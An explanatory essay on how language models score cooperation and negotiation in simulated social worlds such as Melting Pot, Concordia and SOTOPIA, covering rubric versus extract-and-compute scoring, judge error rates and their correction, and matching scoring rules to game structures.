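# Language models as scorers of cooperation in open-ended social simulations

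## Why simulated social worlds need a language model to keep score

Many studies of cooperation between AI systems take place in simulated worlds. Researchers put several players into a shared situation, such as a river that somebody has to keep clean or a price that two sides have to agree on, and let them act. Afterwards they want to measure how well each player did and whether the group gained. In some simulations, the program that runs the world records these numbers as it goes. In others, the players' actions and their results are described in ordinary English, so the program produces a long text but no scores. Researchers then usually use a language model to score the text.

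Here, an agent is a language model and its surrounding code, which together play one character. An episode is one complete run of a simulation, and the transcript is its written record. The scorer is the language model that assigns each episode a number.

### Worlds in which a program counts

Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, keeps score by counting. Its players are neural networks that learned by trial and error, and they move around small two-dimensional maps picking things up. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) calls the rules and setting of one such map a substrate. A substrate becomes a scenario when the experimenters fill some of the places with particular co-players, called background players. The suite has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. The players under test, called focal players, may practise on the substrate without limit but have never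 met the background players, so the test shows how they get on with strangers.

In the substrate Clean Up, seven players live beside an orchard and a river. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and past a certain level no more apples grow. A player can clean the river, but only by leaving the orchard, and cleaning earns no points. The program adds one point to a player's total for each apple they pick up, so nobody has to interpret anything. The score for the episode is the mean of the focal players' totals, which Agapiou and colleagues call the focal per-capita return. They could not use the total over all players throughout the suite, because that total is always zero in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss. They suggest using the background players' returns as a second measure, to see whether the focal players prospered at other people's expense.

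Exact counts still leave some choices to the people who run the test. An apple in one substrate is not worth the same as a point in another, so the organisers of a contest on Melting Pot had to put the returns on a common scale. According to AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the contest, the worst existing baseline player in each scenario defines a score of 0 and the best defines a score of 1. The final score averages the results within each of four substrates and then across them.

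Clean Up is a mixed-motive situation, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The arithmetic is easier to see in the substrate Coins, where two players, red and blue, collect coins of both colours. Any coin earns its finder one point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also takes two points from that player. Suppose 100 coins appear, half of each colour, and the players are equally quick. If both take only their own colour, each ends with 50 points. If both take every coin they can, each collects 50 coins but loses 50 points, and both end with zero. If red takes both colours while blue takes only blue coins, red ends with 75 and blue with minus 25. Each player scores more by taking both colours, whatever the other does, yet both do better when each takes only their own. Game theorists call this structure the Prisoner's Dilemma.

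In Coins, the behaviour that earns the focal player the most can depend on its co-players. Some background players retaliate. One kind starts grabbing for 150 steps once the focal player has taken three coins of the other colour in a short period. The focal player scores best against that partner by leaving the other colour alone, but scores best by grabbing when its partner always holds back. A high return may therefore come from cooperation in one scenario and exploitation in another. People have no reason to dispute the return itself, even if they disagree about what it means.

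### Worlds made of prose

Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released in 2023, gives up the counter so that agents can act freely. Its design, described in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023), comes from tabletop role-playing games, in which players say what their characters try to do and a storyteller decides what happens. In Concordia, the storyteller is the game master, a combination of language model and code that runs the simulated world.

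In a Clean Up village built this way, three agents might play Alice, Bob and Carol. On Alice's turn, the program gathers text about her (her memories, her circumstances, perhaps a plan) and prompts a language model for what she does next. The model might return "Alice offers Bob ten coins to help her clear the river, and pays half in advance." The game master checks this attempt against the state of the world. If Alice has no coins, it tells her that the action is invalid. Otherwise it writes an event statement, such as "Alice finds Bob at the mill, makes her offer and hands him five coins," and works out that Alice now has five fewer coins and Bob five more. It then sends Alice and Bob each an observation, a sentence about the meeting. Carol, who was in the orchard, receives nothing. Bob's agent decides his reply on Bob's turn.

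The language model samples the event *e* from its distribution, *e* ~ *p*(· | *z*, *a*), where *z* is the game master's description of the world and *a* is the attempted action. The same offer in the same village can therefore turn out differently on a second run, whereas in Coins the rule for what a coin is worth never changes.

A finished simulation leaves a transcript and a few numbers. Vezhnevets and colleagues call these numbers grounded variables, which are quantities such as money or votes that the experimenter picks in advance and the game master keeps up to date. A program can read them, so finding out who has the most coins doesn't require a scorer. But unless the designer has written code to update the variables, a language model has already judged how each event changed them. The variables also leave out much of what matters about cooperation, such as whether Bob turned up at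 the river, whether Alice got his help by a fair offer or by a threat, and whether Carol, who paid nothing, ate the apples. A designer can add a variable for anything foreseen, but agents are allowed to act in prose because they may do something nobody foresaw.

Vezhnevets and colleagues regard the missing payoffs as an advantage. They point out that game theory requires the modeller to specify in advance how every combination of choices turns into gains and losses, which the modeller often does not know. Concordia agents have no utility function, and the model can run without payoffs. This is a good argument when the aim is to watch a society develop, but anyone who wants to rank the agents still has to get payoffs from somewhere at the end.

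*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the library, which lets designers choose what to count in code and what to have a language model judge. The game master is now built from interchangeable components, each of which can mix ordinary code with calls to a language model. A designer can hard-code the orchard and its harvest, or have the model generate everything about the river. Some users also apply a language model after the simulation ends. The United Nations University offers a web tool, built on Concordia, in which a model reads the logs of a finished simulation and reconstructs how quantities such as morale or budget changed.

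### A good story is not yet a fair test

People build these worlds for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a score is meaningful. Vezhnevets and colleagues borrow a classification from the theory of role-playing games. An Evaluationist wants to know which AI system performs better, a Dramatist wants a good story, and a Simulationist wants a small world that behaves like the real one. Their example of evaluation is the Concordia Contest, which was held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* (2025).

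Evaluation needs scenarios that present the same challenge on every run, balanced starting positions and a clear measure of success, whereas drama benefits from the opposite. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe a game master that tells the villain, but not the hero, what will happen in the third act, and resolves events by rules that put a satisfying plot above consistent procedure. Suppose such a game master ran the village and had a flood carry off the tools just as Alice had almost secured everybody's help, because the story was due a setback. On another run, with another agent in Alice's place, there is no flood. The second agent will probably get the higher score, and the scorer may be unable to tell from the transcript that luck made the difference.

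Realism can also spoil a test. In a lifelike village, one family might own all the boats, and any agent playing the head of that family will appear to negotiate well, whatever its skill.

Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that no single scenario can serve all these purposes equally well, although one library can support them all. They argue from game design and offer no experiment, but the conflict between plot and procedure seems hard to deny. A scorer that reads every transcript perfectly could therefore still produce an unfair ranking if the simulated world was unfair.

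### Asking a model for the reward

Prompting a language model for a score has an early source in reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour. A reward formula is hard to write when the aim is something like "negotiate stubbornly", and learning one from data takes many labelled examples. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed prompting GPT-3 for the reward instead.

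The prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (as a few examples or a short phrase), a text version of the episode, and a question about whether the behaviour met the objective. A small program converted the model's written answer to a number, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and the learning agent, a small neural network, received that number as its reward.

The experiments tested GPT-3 as a scorer in simple games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. The objective was a user's taste for fairness, such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the sum. In the matrix games, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each pick one of two actions and a table gives their payoffs. GPT-3 had to identify which outcomes gave the greatest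 total welfare, equal rewards, or the best result for the worse-off player, or were Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player could gain without the other losing. In DealOrNoDeal, two players divide books, hats and balls, and the objective was a negotiating style.

Labelling accuracy is the rate at which the model's rewards matched the true ones. The baseline was a small model trained on the same examples or, in the matrix games, GPT-3 with no objective in the prompt. These are the averages in *Reward Design with Language Models*:

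| Task | Labelling accuracy, GPT-3 | Labelling accuracy, baseline | Accuracy of agents trained on GPT-3's rewards | Accuracy of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Results look worst on the matrix games partly because an answer counted as wrong if it included even one wrong outcome. The agents did better than the labels because an agent needs to learn only one correct outcome. A more telling result is that shuffling the payoffs among the actions lowered accuracy for most of the objectives. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training data included the standard payoff tables and that its answers came partly from memorization.

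GPT-3 is several generations old and these accuracies are out of date, but the set-up is still used. Kwon and colleagues could compute an accuracy because every objective in the table had an exact definition in code. Even the negotiators in DealOrNoDeal exchanged coded moves, such as a proposal of one book and two hats, rather than free conversation. A program could have scored all of these objectives. The village by the river has no such definition to check a language model's scores against.

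They came closest to that harder case in a pilot with ten people, who each chose a negotiating style and explained it through three examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, these users rated agents trained towards their style 3.72 on average and agents trained towards the opposite style 1.56. The gap is large, but an agent trained to do the opposite of what the user wants is a weak baseline.

Kwon and colleagues contrasted their method with the usual one at the time, which was to train a language model on large amounts of human feedback to output scores. The term "reward model" now covers both. A trained reward model's scoring rule is stored in its weights, so changing the rule takes new data and more training. Researchers can change a prompted model's rule for each scenario by rewriting the prompt, but the scores then depend on how the model interprets the prompt. Neither kind is always more accurate.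 In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) compared some of each on judging whether a summary is faithful to its article. A specialised model trained on human ratings reached a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, while the best prompted general model reached 0.50. He notes that other researchers have found prompted models ahead in similar comparisons.

More broadly, Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job under different names. Both take in some output and return a measure of its quality, which developers use for training in the first case and testing in the second. Yet by his count, citations between the two fields make up under 10% of the papers they cite, and researchers in each field keep rediscovering problems already known in the other. He still advises against using the same measure for both training and testing because,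 by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Researchers have since used prompted scorers well beyond small games. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds. Its developers had no access to the games' internal state, so they had Google's Gemini model score the agent from screen images and a goal in words, and trained the agent on those scores. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) scores strategies written in free prose. One prompt has a model work out which actions the strategy triggers and what state they lead to, and another has it add up the points under a written rubric. Because the two steps are separate, a person can check whether a wrong total came from misreading the strategy or miscounting the points.

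## How a transcript becomes a number

Designers score transcripts in two main ways. In extract-and-compute scoring, a language model answers factual questions about what happened, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. In rubric rating, the model scores the transcript itself, following written criteria. Haggling is a good test case for both methods because it is easy to say what a price is worth to each side but surprisingly hard to say whether two characters have agreed on one.

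*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia Contest's haggling substrate, in which two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over prices for several rounds. In one episode a seller, Maeve, tells a buyer, Linnea, that she paid two coins for each apple and would take one and a half. Later she turns down one coin as too low and proposes one and a quarter, adding "That seems fair, wouldn't you say?" The published quotations end with that offer and include none of Linnea's replies. A language model summarised the episode for the organisers and described it as ending in an agreement.

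Suppose that in the scenario each apple costs Maeve 1 coin and Linnea can resell it for 3. If Maeve sells Linnea an apple for 1.25, Maeve gains 0.25 coins and Linnea gains 1.75. If they don't make a deal, both get 0. Now suppose the episode runs out just after Linnea answers, "I suppose that's fair. Let me count my coins." She may have bought the apple or just been stalling.

### Asking for facts and computing the score

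An extract-and-compute scorer starts from the transcript and a few numbers that the designer supplies. Those numbers should include Maeve's cost and Linnea's resale value, because the program that set up the scenario already has them and the characters may misstate them. Maeve's remark about paying two coins is a bluff, so a scorer that took her cost from the dialogue would record a sale at 1.25 coins as a loss of 0.75, when she gained 0.25.

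The transcript may also describe the same moment twice, once in the dialogue and once in the game master's event statement. If the game master has written that Linnea buys the apple for 1.25 coins, the scorer only has to copy the price. In this case the game master has already decided that "I suppose that's fair" amounts to a purchase, perhaps without any instruction about what counts as one.

Designers can shift more of the scoring into the simulation by making money one of the grounded variables that Vezhnevets and colleagues describe. A program could then compare how much money the two agents have before and after the episode, without having to determine whether they made a deal. This works only if the money changes hands before the episode ends, because a promise to pay tomorrow doesn't change either agent's balance.

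Otherwise the scorer has to answer closed questions, such as "Did the buyer and the seller agree on a price?" and "If so, how many coins per apple?" The first question needs a definition of agreement. Linnea's reply counts as agreement if polite assent is enough, but not if the buyer has to accept explicitly or hand over the money. If the prompt doesn't define agreement, the model may apply different definitions in different episodes. The second question needs a common unit for prices. Another merchant in the contest, Ivy, offers "three coins and seven pence", which can't go into a formula until somebody decides how many pence make a coin.

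The program then has to convert the model's answers into values. "Yes, at about one and a quarter" is a clear answer, but a program that expects digits can't parse it. The designer can ask the model again, drop the episode, or count it as no deal, but the last option records a formatting mistake as a failed negotiation.

The arithmetic is the only step that can't misread anything. At a price of *p*, Maeve gets *p* − 1 and Linnea gets 3 − *p*. Mistakes from the earlier steps pass straight through it, though, and they do different kinds of damage:

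| What the scorer reads | Maeve's score | Linnea's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deal at 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
| A deal at 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the true price was 1.25, reading it as 1.50 doubles Maeve's score but doesn't change the pair's total. Missing the deal reduces that total to zero. Some misread prices are therefore acceptable in a study of how much the pair gained, but not in one that ranks sellers.

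Some designers avoid the question of agreement by keeping the offers as numbers. AgenticPay, a software tool for simulated price negotiations, has a setting for how close two prices must be to count as an agreement. In its sample configuration, the buyer will pay at most 120, the seller will accept no less than 80, and neither can see the other's limit. A formula combines the buyer's savings, the seller's profit and the time taken, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. According to AgenticPay's *Core Concepts*, the program stores the seller's current price and the buyer's latest offer alongside the conversation. If those are 130 and 100, comparing them is enough to show that there is no deal yet, without using a language model. However, anything the merchants arrange outside those two numbers, such as a lower price in return for help with the harvest, doesn't count.

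The contest's own scorer was a language-model reward model that based its scores on the outcomes the game master had generated. Smith and colleagues give its prompts and formulas in the published code, not in the paper.

### Asking for marks

The best-known rubric for social simulations comes from *SOTOPIA*, an environment in which two characters talk to each other, each with a goal the other can't see. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to help write its 90 scenarios and 40 characters, then checked and corrected them by hand. Each character has an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Friends, relatives and romantic partners can see everything in each other's profiles except the secret, acquaintances see a few facts, and strangers see nothing.

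The agents take turns, up to 20 in total. On each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave, and the program adds the action to the history. SOTOPIA has no game master to decide whether an action worked, so if an agent writes that it calls an ambulance, the record doesn't show whether one came. The scorer therefore has to judge what happened as a result of the agents' actions as well as how they behaved.

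After the episode, GPT-4 scores each agent on seven dimensions, which Zhou and colleagues call SOTOPIA-EVAL. The table lists the dimensions and the average scores of the strongest and weakest of the four language models they tested as agents, one of which was GPT-4 itself.

| Dimension | Range | What the scorer has to work out | GPT-4 | MPT-30b-chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 7.62 | 4.10 | 3.52 |
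| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 9.28 | 6.17 | 3.11 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned things that were new and important to it | 3.73 | 2.11 | 1.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether its relationship or reputation got better or worse | 1.94 | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost, now and later | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
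| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke moral rules or laws | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The scorer needs more information than either agent had. Human raters, who worked from the same instructions as GPT-4, saw both characters' complete goals and backgrounds. GPT-4 needs these too, because it has to restate the agent's goals before scoring the goal dimension and name what the agent's character wanted to hide before scoring the secret dimension. For each dimension, it writes out its reasoning and then gives a whole number. To score relationship, for example, it has to describe how the characters stood before the episode and what changed before choosing a score from −5 to 5.

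The written reasoning makes the score easier to follow, but it doesn't define how much achievement each score represents. In one SOTOPIA scenario, a phone is on sale for $650. The buyer's target is $454 and the seller's is $610, and each will get an unspecified "penalty" for a price significantly worse than the target and a bonus for a better one. If they settle at $530, the buyer has missed by $76 and the seller by $80. The instructions define 0 as minimal achievement and 10 as complete achievement, but they don't specify how many points to deduct for missing by $76. Two scorers could both follow the rubric and give the buyer a 7 and a 4.

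The human raters' guidelines included sample ratings with comments. These showed that a free pizza deserves only 1 point of material benefit, that a 5 for relationship means something like strangers becoming best friends, and that −10 for social rules means a serious crime. The instructions that Zhou and colleagues print for GPT-4 contain no such examples. The researchers did try describing each band of the scale to GPT-4 in words, but this didn't bring its ratings closer to people's.

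The same rubric would produce a different kind of error on Linnea's ambiguous reply than extract-and-compute scoring does. A rubric scorer can give Maeve a 5 for goal completion. That may be a sensible way to express doubt about whether Linnea bought the apple, but a seller who definitely made a sale at a mediocre price would get the same mark. If the scorer wrongly counts the apple as sold, the mistake raises Maeve's marks for goal completion and financial benefit, and perhaps for relationship too.

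### Seven marks, one average

The overall SOTOPIA score is the plain average of the seven marks. Each dimension's range is ten points wide, so the dimensions formally have equal weight, and a point on any of them moves the average by one seventh of a point. The ranges start at different values, however, which makes the average odd to read. A perfect agent scores 40/7, or about 5.7, because the maximum is 0 for keeping secrets and obeying rules, and 5 for relationship and finances. An agent that says nothing and leaves at once gets the maximum for secrets and rules.

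In effect the weights are far from equal, because scores vary much more on some dimensions than on others. The differences in the table between GPT-4 and MPT-30b-chat add up to 10.09 points, or 1.44 in the average. Goal completion and believability account for about two thirds of that gap, while secrets and social rules together slightly reduce it. If every agent gets nearly full marks for obeying social rules, those rules have little effect on the ranking, however important the designers think they are.

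In rare cases, however, an agent that commits a serious crime to achieve its goal completely could get 10 for the goal and −10 for social rules. On those two dimensions, it would tie with an agent that achieved nothing and harmed nobody. Few people would choose this trade-off, but it follows from averaging, because each point gained for the goal offsets a point lost for social rules.

Averaging can also hide the most important result. Zhou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 play each other in 20 particularly difficult tasks. GPT-4, as scorer, gave the people 5.95 for goal completion and the GPT-4 agents 4.85, a statistically significant difference. Averaging all seven published marks gives the people 2.68 and GPT-4 2.59. Dividing by seven shrinks the lead in goal completion to 0.16, and the people lost more than half of that by breaking social rules a little more often or more seriously.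 Whether 0.09 is a fair summary depends on how much a broken rule should count, and a plain average fixes that weight without justification.

### What misreading does to a comparison

Readers might hope that a scorer's mistakes cancel out over many episodes. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a deal took place, simple algebra shows when they do. Let *q* be the share of episodes in which an agent truly makes a deal. Suppose the scorer misses a share *a* of the true deals and reads a share *b* of the failures as deals. The measured deal rate *m* is then

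*m* = (1 − *a*)*q* + *b*(1 − *q*).

The first term covers deals the scorer recognised, and the second covers failures it mistook for deals. Rearranging gives *m* = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q*. Running more episodes makes the estimate of *m* more precise but does not bring it closer to *q*.

Medical statisticians have long used this relation for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In one of the paper's cases, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. With the same error rates in a haggling simulation, an agent that never makes a deal would have a measured deal rate of 0.30, and one that always does would have a rate of 0.90. The measured rate would be too high for true rates below 0.75 and too low for those above it.

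When *a* and *b* are the same for two agents, the measured gap between their deal rates is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. If both errors are 0.1, that factor is 0.8. Agents with true deal rates of 0.40 and 0.60 then have measured rates of 0.42 and 0.58, so the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The agents stay in the same order, but chance variation hardly shrinks, so the experimenters need roughly 50% more episodes to detect the smaller gap equally reliably.

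The order may not survive if the scorer makes more mistakes about one agent than about the other. Imagine that one agent is so courteous that its refusals sound like acceptances, while another says plainly that it is leaving. The scorer misses a tenth of the true deals for both, but its errors on failures differ:

| Agent | True deal rate *q* | Missed deals *a* | Failures read as deals *b* | Measured deal rate *m* |
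|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Plain | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

The plain agent makes more deals but gets the lower score. If every deal is worth 0.25 coins to the seller, as in Maeve's case, the courteous agent's average is measured as 0.150 instead of the true 0.125, and the plain agent's as 0.135 instead of 0.1375.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found error rates that differ in this way outside social simulations. He had language models judge the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. He measured judge quality with Youden's *J*, which is the same factor 1 − *a* − *b*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When Mistral Large judged answers to the biology questions, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and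 0.09 for Gemma's.

On the mathematics questions, the same judge's raw verdicts gave a difference in accuracy of −0.046 between the two models, when the true difference was +0.003. The models were almost tied, so the false gap matters more here than the change of sign. Examination answers are very different from haggling over apples. But if a judge's errors depend on who wrote the answer to a biology question, they probably also depend on who wrote a negotiator's lines, where differences in manner are much larger.

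If the error rates are known, anybody can undo the damage by turning the formula around:

*q* = (*m* − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The correction recovers 0.50 for the courteous agent and 0.55 for the plain one if each agent gets its own *b*. If both get the average *b*, 0.2, it gives the courteous agent 0.57 and the plain one 0.49. That puts the plain agent 0.09 behind, compared with 0.06 in the raw scores. In Fiedler's simulations, too, when the judge's quality differed enough between the models, correcting both with one shared set of error rates biased the comparison more than leaving the scores uncorrected.

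Estimating *a* and *b* separately for each agent requires people to read and label transcripts. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the courteous agent would need about 640 labelled episodes, half of them true deals, to get a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide, even if the model alone scored an unlimited number of other episodes. That interval would still be twice as wide as the gap between the two agents. For differences this small, a designer would do better to reduce the errors, for instance by requiring an explicit acceptance, than to correct for them afterwards.

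### What each design can see and how people can check it

A formula for haggling uses only the price and whether anyone agreed to it. Suppose Maeve got her 1.25 coins by threatening to tell Linnea's husband about a debt. Her score is still 0.25, unless the designer anticipated threats and added a question about them. The main reason to use a rubric scorer is that it can lower Maeve's marks for social rules and relationship even if the designer didn't anticipate threats.

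A rubric achieves that breadth by leaving many contestable choices to the model. The model decides how bad the threat was, how far $530 falls short of $454, and whether a piece of information was important, and it does so afresh in each episode. With a well-written set of factual questions, the model decides very little, and choices such as what a coin is worth or whether a threat should cancel a profit are set out in a formula that anybody can read.

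Checking the scores also differs between the two cases. To audit an extraction, a person looks for the sale in the transcript and compares its price with the one the model extracted. If the model got it wrong, the person corrects it and the program recalculates the score. Anyone who dislikes the formula can change it and rescore every episode without running the language model again.

Nothing in the transcript corresponds to a score of 6 for goal completion, so an auditor has to check it by asking other raters what they would have given. For SOTOPIA, rating an episode took 10 to 15 minutes and paid $12.40 an hour. Zhou and colleagues report that only 43 of 235 applicants passed the qualification test and that two of them rated each episode. The model's written reasoning makes some mistakes easy to find, because a reader can check a claim such as "Linnea bought the apple" against the transcript.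 But a reader who finds a mistake still doesn't know how many points to take off, and the reasoning may not fully explain why the model chose the number.

Designers can use both methods on the same episode. Smith and colleagues ranked the agents by score and also had a language model rate ten traits, including fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, from 1 to 5 with a short rationale for each. They used these ratings to help explain why some agents did better than others. A designer could also make the scorer establish the facts first and then give marks without changing them, which would at least stop it from treating Linnea as a buyer under one heading but not another.

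Neither method helps if the transcript doesn't contain the answer. Lee and colleagues assume that human raters agree on the correct label or have a procedure for settling disagreements. But two careful readers could disagree about whether "I suppose that's fair. Let me count my coins" is an acceptance, and nothing else in the episode would show who is right. The simulation can prevent this by having the game master require Linnea to accept or refuse before it ends the episode.

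## Why the scoring rule has to fit the scenario

Even a scorer that records exactly who agreed to what in a transcript needs a rule for what the agreement is worth. A rule that works well in one scenario can give absurd results in another.

### The same act in different settings

In the labour scenarios that Smith and colleagues describe, workers choose between striking and working. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everybody's wages, but each worker is tempted to keep earning while the others strike. An agent can solve this problem by persuading its colleagues to strike together and then keeping its word. Suppose two apple sellers in Fruitville promise each other not to sell below 2 coins. Each is tempted to undercut the other, so they too have to build trust and keep a promise. A rule that rewards agents for making a joint plan and sticking to it would give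 both groups full marks.

The sellers' plan looks worse when the score includes the buyers' gains. Suppose an apple costs the sellers 1 coin, six buyers value one at 3 coins and four value one at 1.5. If the sellers compete, the price is 1.25 and all ten buyers get an apple. The sellers gain 2.5 coins and the buyers gain 11.5. If the sellers fix the price at 2, four buyers drop out, and the sellers and buyers gain 6 coins each as groups. Fixing the price more than doubles the sellers' profit but lowers the combined gain from 14 coins to 12.

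Counting outsiders doesn't fully separate the two cases, because a strike also has an outsider, the boss, who pays the higher wages and loses output during the strike. A rule that adds up everybody's money might therefore give the strikers a low score too. People who approve of the strike usually give other reasons, such as an unfair wage cut or the boss's greater power. Anyone who writes a rule that rewards strikers relies on reasons like these, even if the rule doesn't mention them.

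The scoring rule also has to treat lying differently in different scenarios. In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and win by convincing the others that they are villagers. All the players accept this, and a wolf who confesses at the start spoils the game. A merchant who tells her partner that their shipment sank, when she actually sold it to someone else, has broken her word and cost him money. Maeve's bluff about paying two coins for her apples falls between these cases. Many hagglers expect bluffing, and the designer has to decide whether people in Fruitville do.

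The third case is conceding. Suppose Maeve, whose apples cost her 1 coin, asks Linnea for 2.5 and comes down by 0.25 at a time. If Linnea starts at 1.5 and comes up at the same pace, they meet at 2 after two concessions each, and both gain 1 coin. If Linnea offers 1.25 and never moves, Maeve makes five concessions and gains 0.25 to Linnea's 1.75. A rule that gives a point for every concession would give Maeve 2 points in the first case and 5 in the second, where she is exploited. Adding up the pair's gains doesn't show the difference either, because the total is 2 coins both times. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about a character selling a car, who might push the price up if the buyer is eager but threaten to walk away from a very low offer.

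In all three pairs, whether the act is cooperative depends on things outside the act itself, namely the payoffs, what the other players will do, what anyone promised and who else is affected. Game theory gives an exact account of the first two. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Write *R* for what each gets if both cooperate and *P* for what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The order of these four payoffs determines the game:

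| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* | Defect | Defect |
| Stag Hunt | *R* > *T* > *P* > *S* | Cooperate | Defect |
| Chicken | *T* > *R* > *S* > *P* | Defect | Cooperate |

In a Stag Hunt, an agent that defects because it expects the other player to defect avoids a pointless loss, but in Chicken the same decision leads to the worst outcome for both players. The table describes a single round, and repetition can change the best reply again, because a player who defects in one round may be worse off in later ones. The table also leaves out promises and outsiders such as the apple buyers.

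### Recognising which game a story contains

To fit a rule to the game, a designer has to know which game a piece of prose describes. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, found this surprisingly hard for both people and models. They wanted a large set of short scenarios with known structures, on which they could test how cooperative language models are. They used four games:

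- In the dictator game, one party decides how to split something and the other has to accept.
- In their ultimatum game, the second party can refuse its share, but the first keeps its own either way. They changed the usual rule because they struggled to find convincing reasons why the first party's share would vanish too.
- In the punishment game, somebody chooses a harsh, proportionate or lenient response to a broken agreement or an unjustified harm.
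- The fourth was the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Numerical payoffs made it difficult to write Prisoner's Dilemmas, so Chan and colleagues replaced them with three statements. Both parties prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and whatever a party gains by defecting comes at the other's expense. The first statement means *R* > *P* and the second means *T* > *R* and *P* > *S*, which already gives the full order when the payoffs are symmetric. The third follows from the other two, but including it meant that writers had to spell out the harm. Writers also had to explain why each statement held in their story and why the parties would, or would never, meet again.

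Crowdworkers wrote some of the scenarios, which the researchers then corrected or rejected. GPT-3 wrote another 1,200, and three contractors checked each of these against a list of yes-or-no questions. The researchers then answered the same questions for 20 scenarios per game and counted a scenario as a false positive if any of their answers differed from the contractors' majority.

| Game | Rejected, written by people | Rejected, written by GPT-3 | False positives in the contractors' checks |
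|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator and ultimatum | 17 of 118 | 285 of 400 | 28% |
| Punishment | 5 of 99 | 106 of 400 | 30% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 34 of 80 | 264 of 400 | 85% |

The first two columns aren't comparable, because the researchers repaired many of the human-written scenarios before accepting them. Many of the failed Prisoner's Dilemmas from crowdworkers were really Chicken or a Stag Hunt. A single disputed answer was enough to count against a scenario, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that 85% of the scenarios contained the wrong game. The contractors had the most trouble judging whether the explanations of the parties' incentives made sense.

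Chan and colleagues also tried models as checkers. On 30 punishment scenarios, a later version of GPT-3 did about as well as the majority judgment of crowdworkers. With one group of questions, 4 of the 27 scenarios the model accepted were wrong, compared with 2 of 26 for the crowdworkers. With another group, none of the 16 it accepted were wrong, compared with 4 of 25 for the crowdworkers. They didn't report testing models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the crowdworkers had done worst.

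Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi's *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024) used GPT-4o to turn 110 descriptions of two-player games into working programs, which matched the descriptions in 77% of cases. Players in those games move at the same time. Games with several turns and private information are harder to recover from text, and *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) adds a separate step to work out what each player knows at each move.

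The largest of these later efforts is *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 wrote 1,816 scenarios about risks from AI, each meant to contain one of six games, and then graded them for realism and correct structure. It passed 97.8% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 98.2% of the Chicken scenarios, but only 65.4% of the Stag Hunts. Because the same model wrote and graded the scenarios, these rates are weak evidence of quality. More persuasively, two people who read 30 of the accepted scenarios without seeing any payoffs chose the same game as each other for 26 of them, although this figure doesn't measure how often they chose the intended game.

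These scenarios are also easier to classify than a transcript would be. In one, a defence minister ranks the possible outcomes of an arms race from best to worst, which agents bargaining over apples rarely do. The risks that GPT-5.1 started from were much less clear-cut. It judged that those involving several parties could each fit an average of three of the six games.

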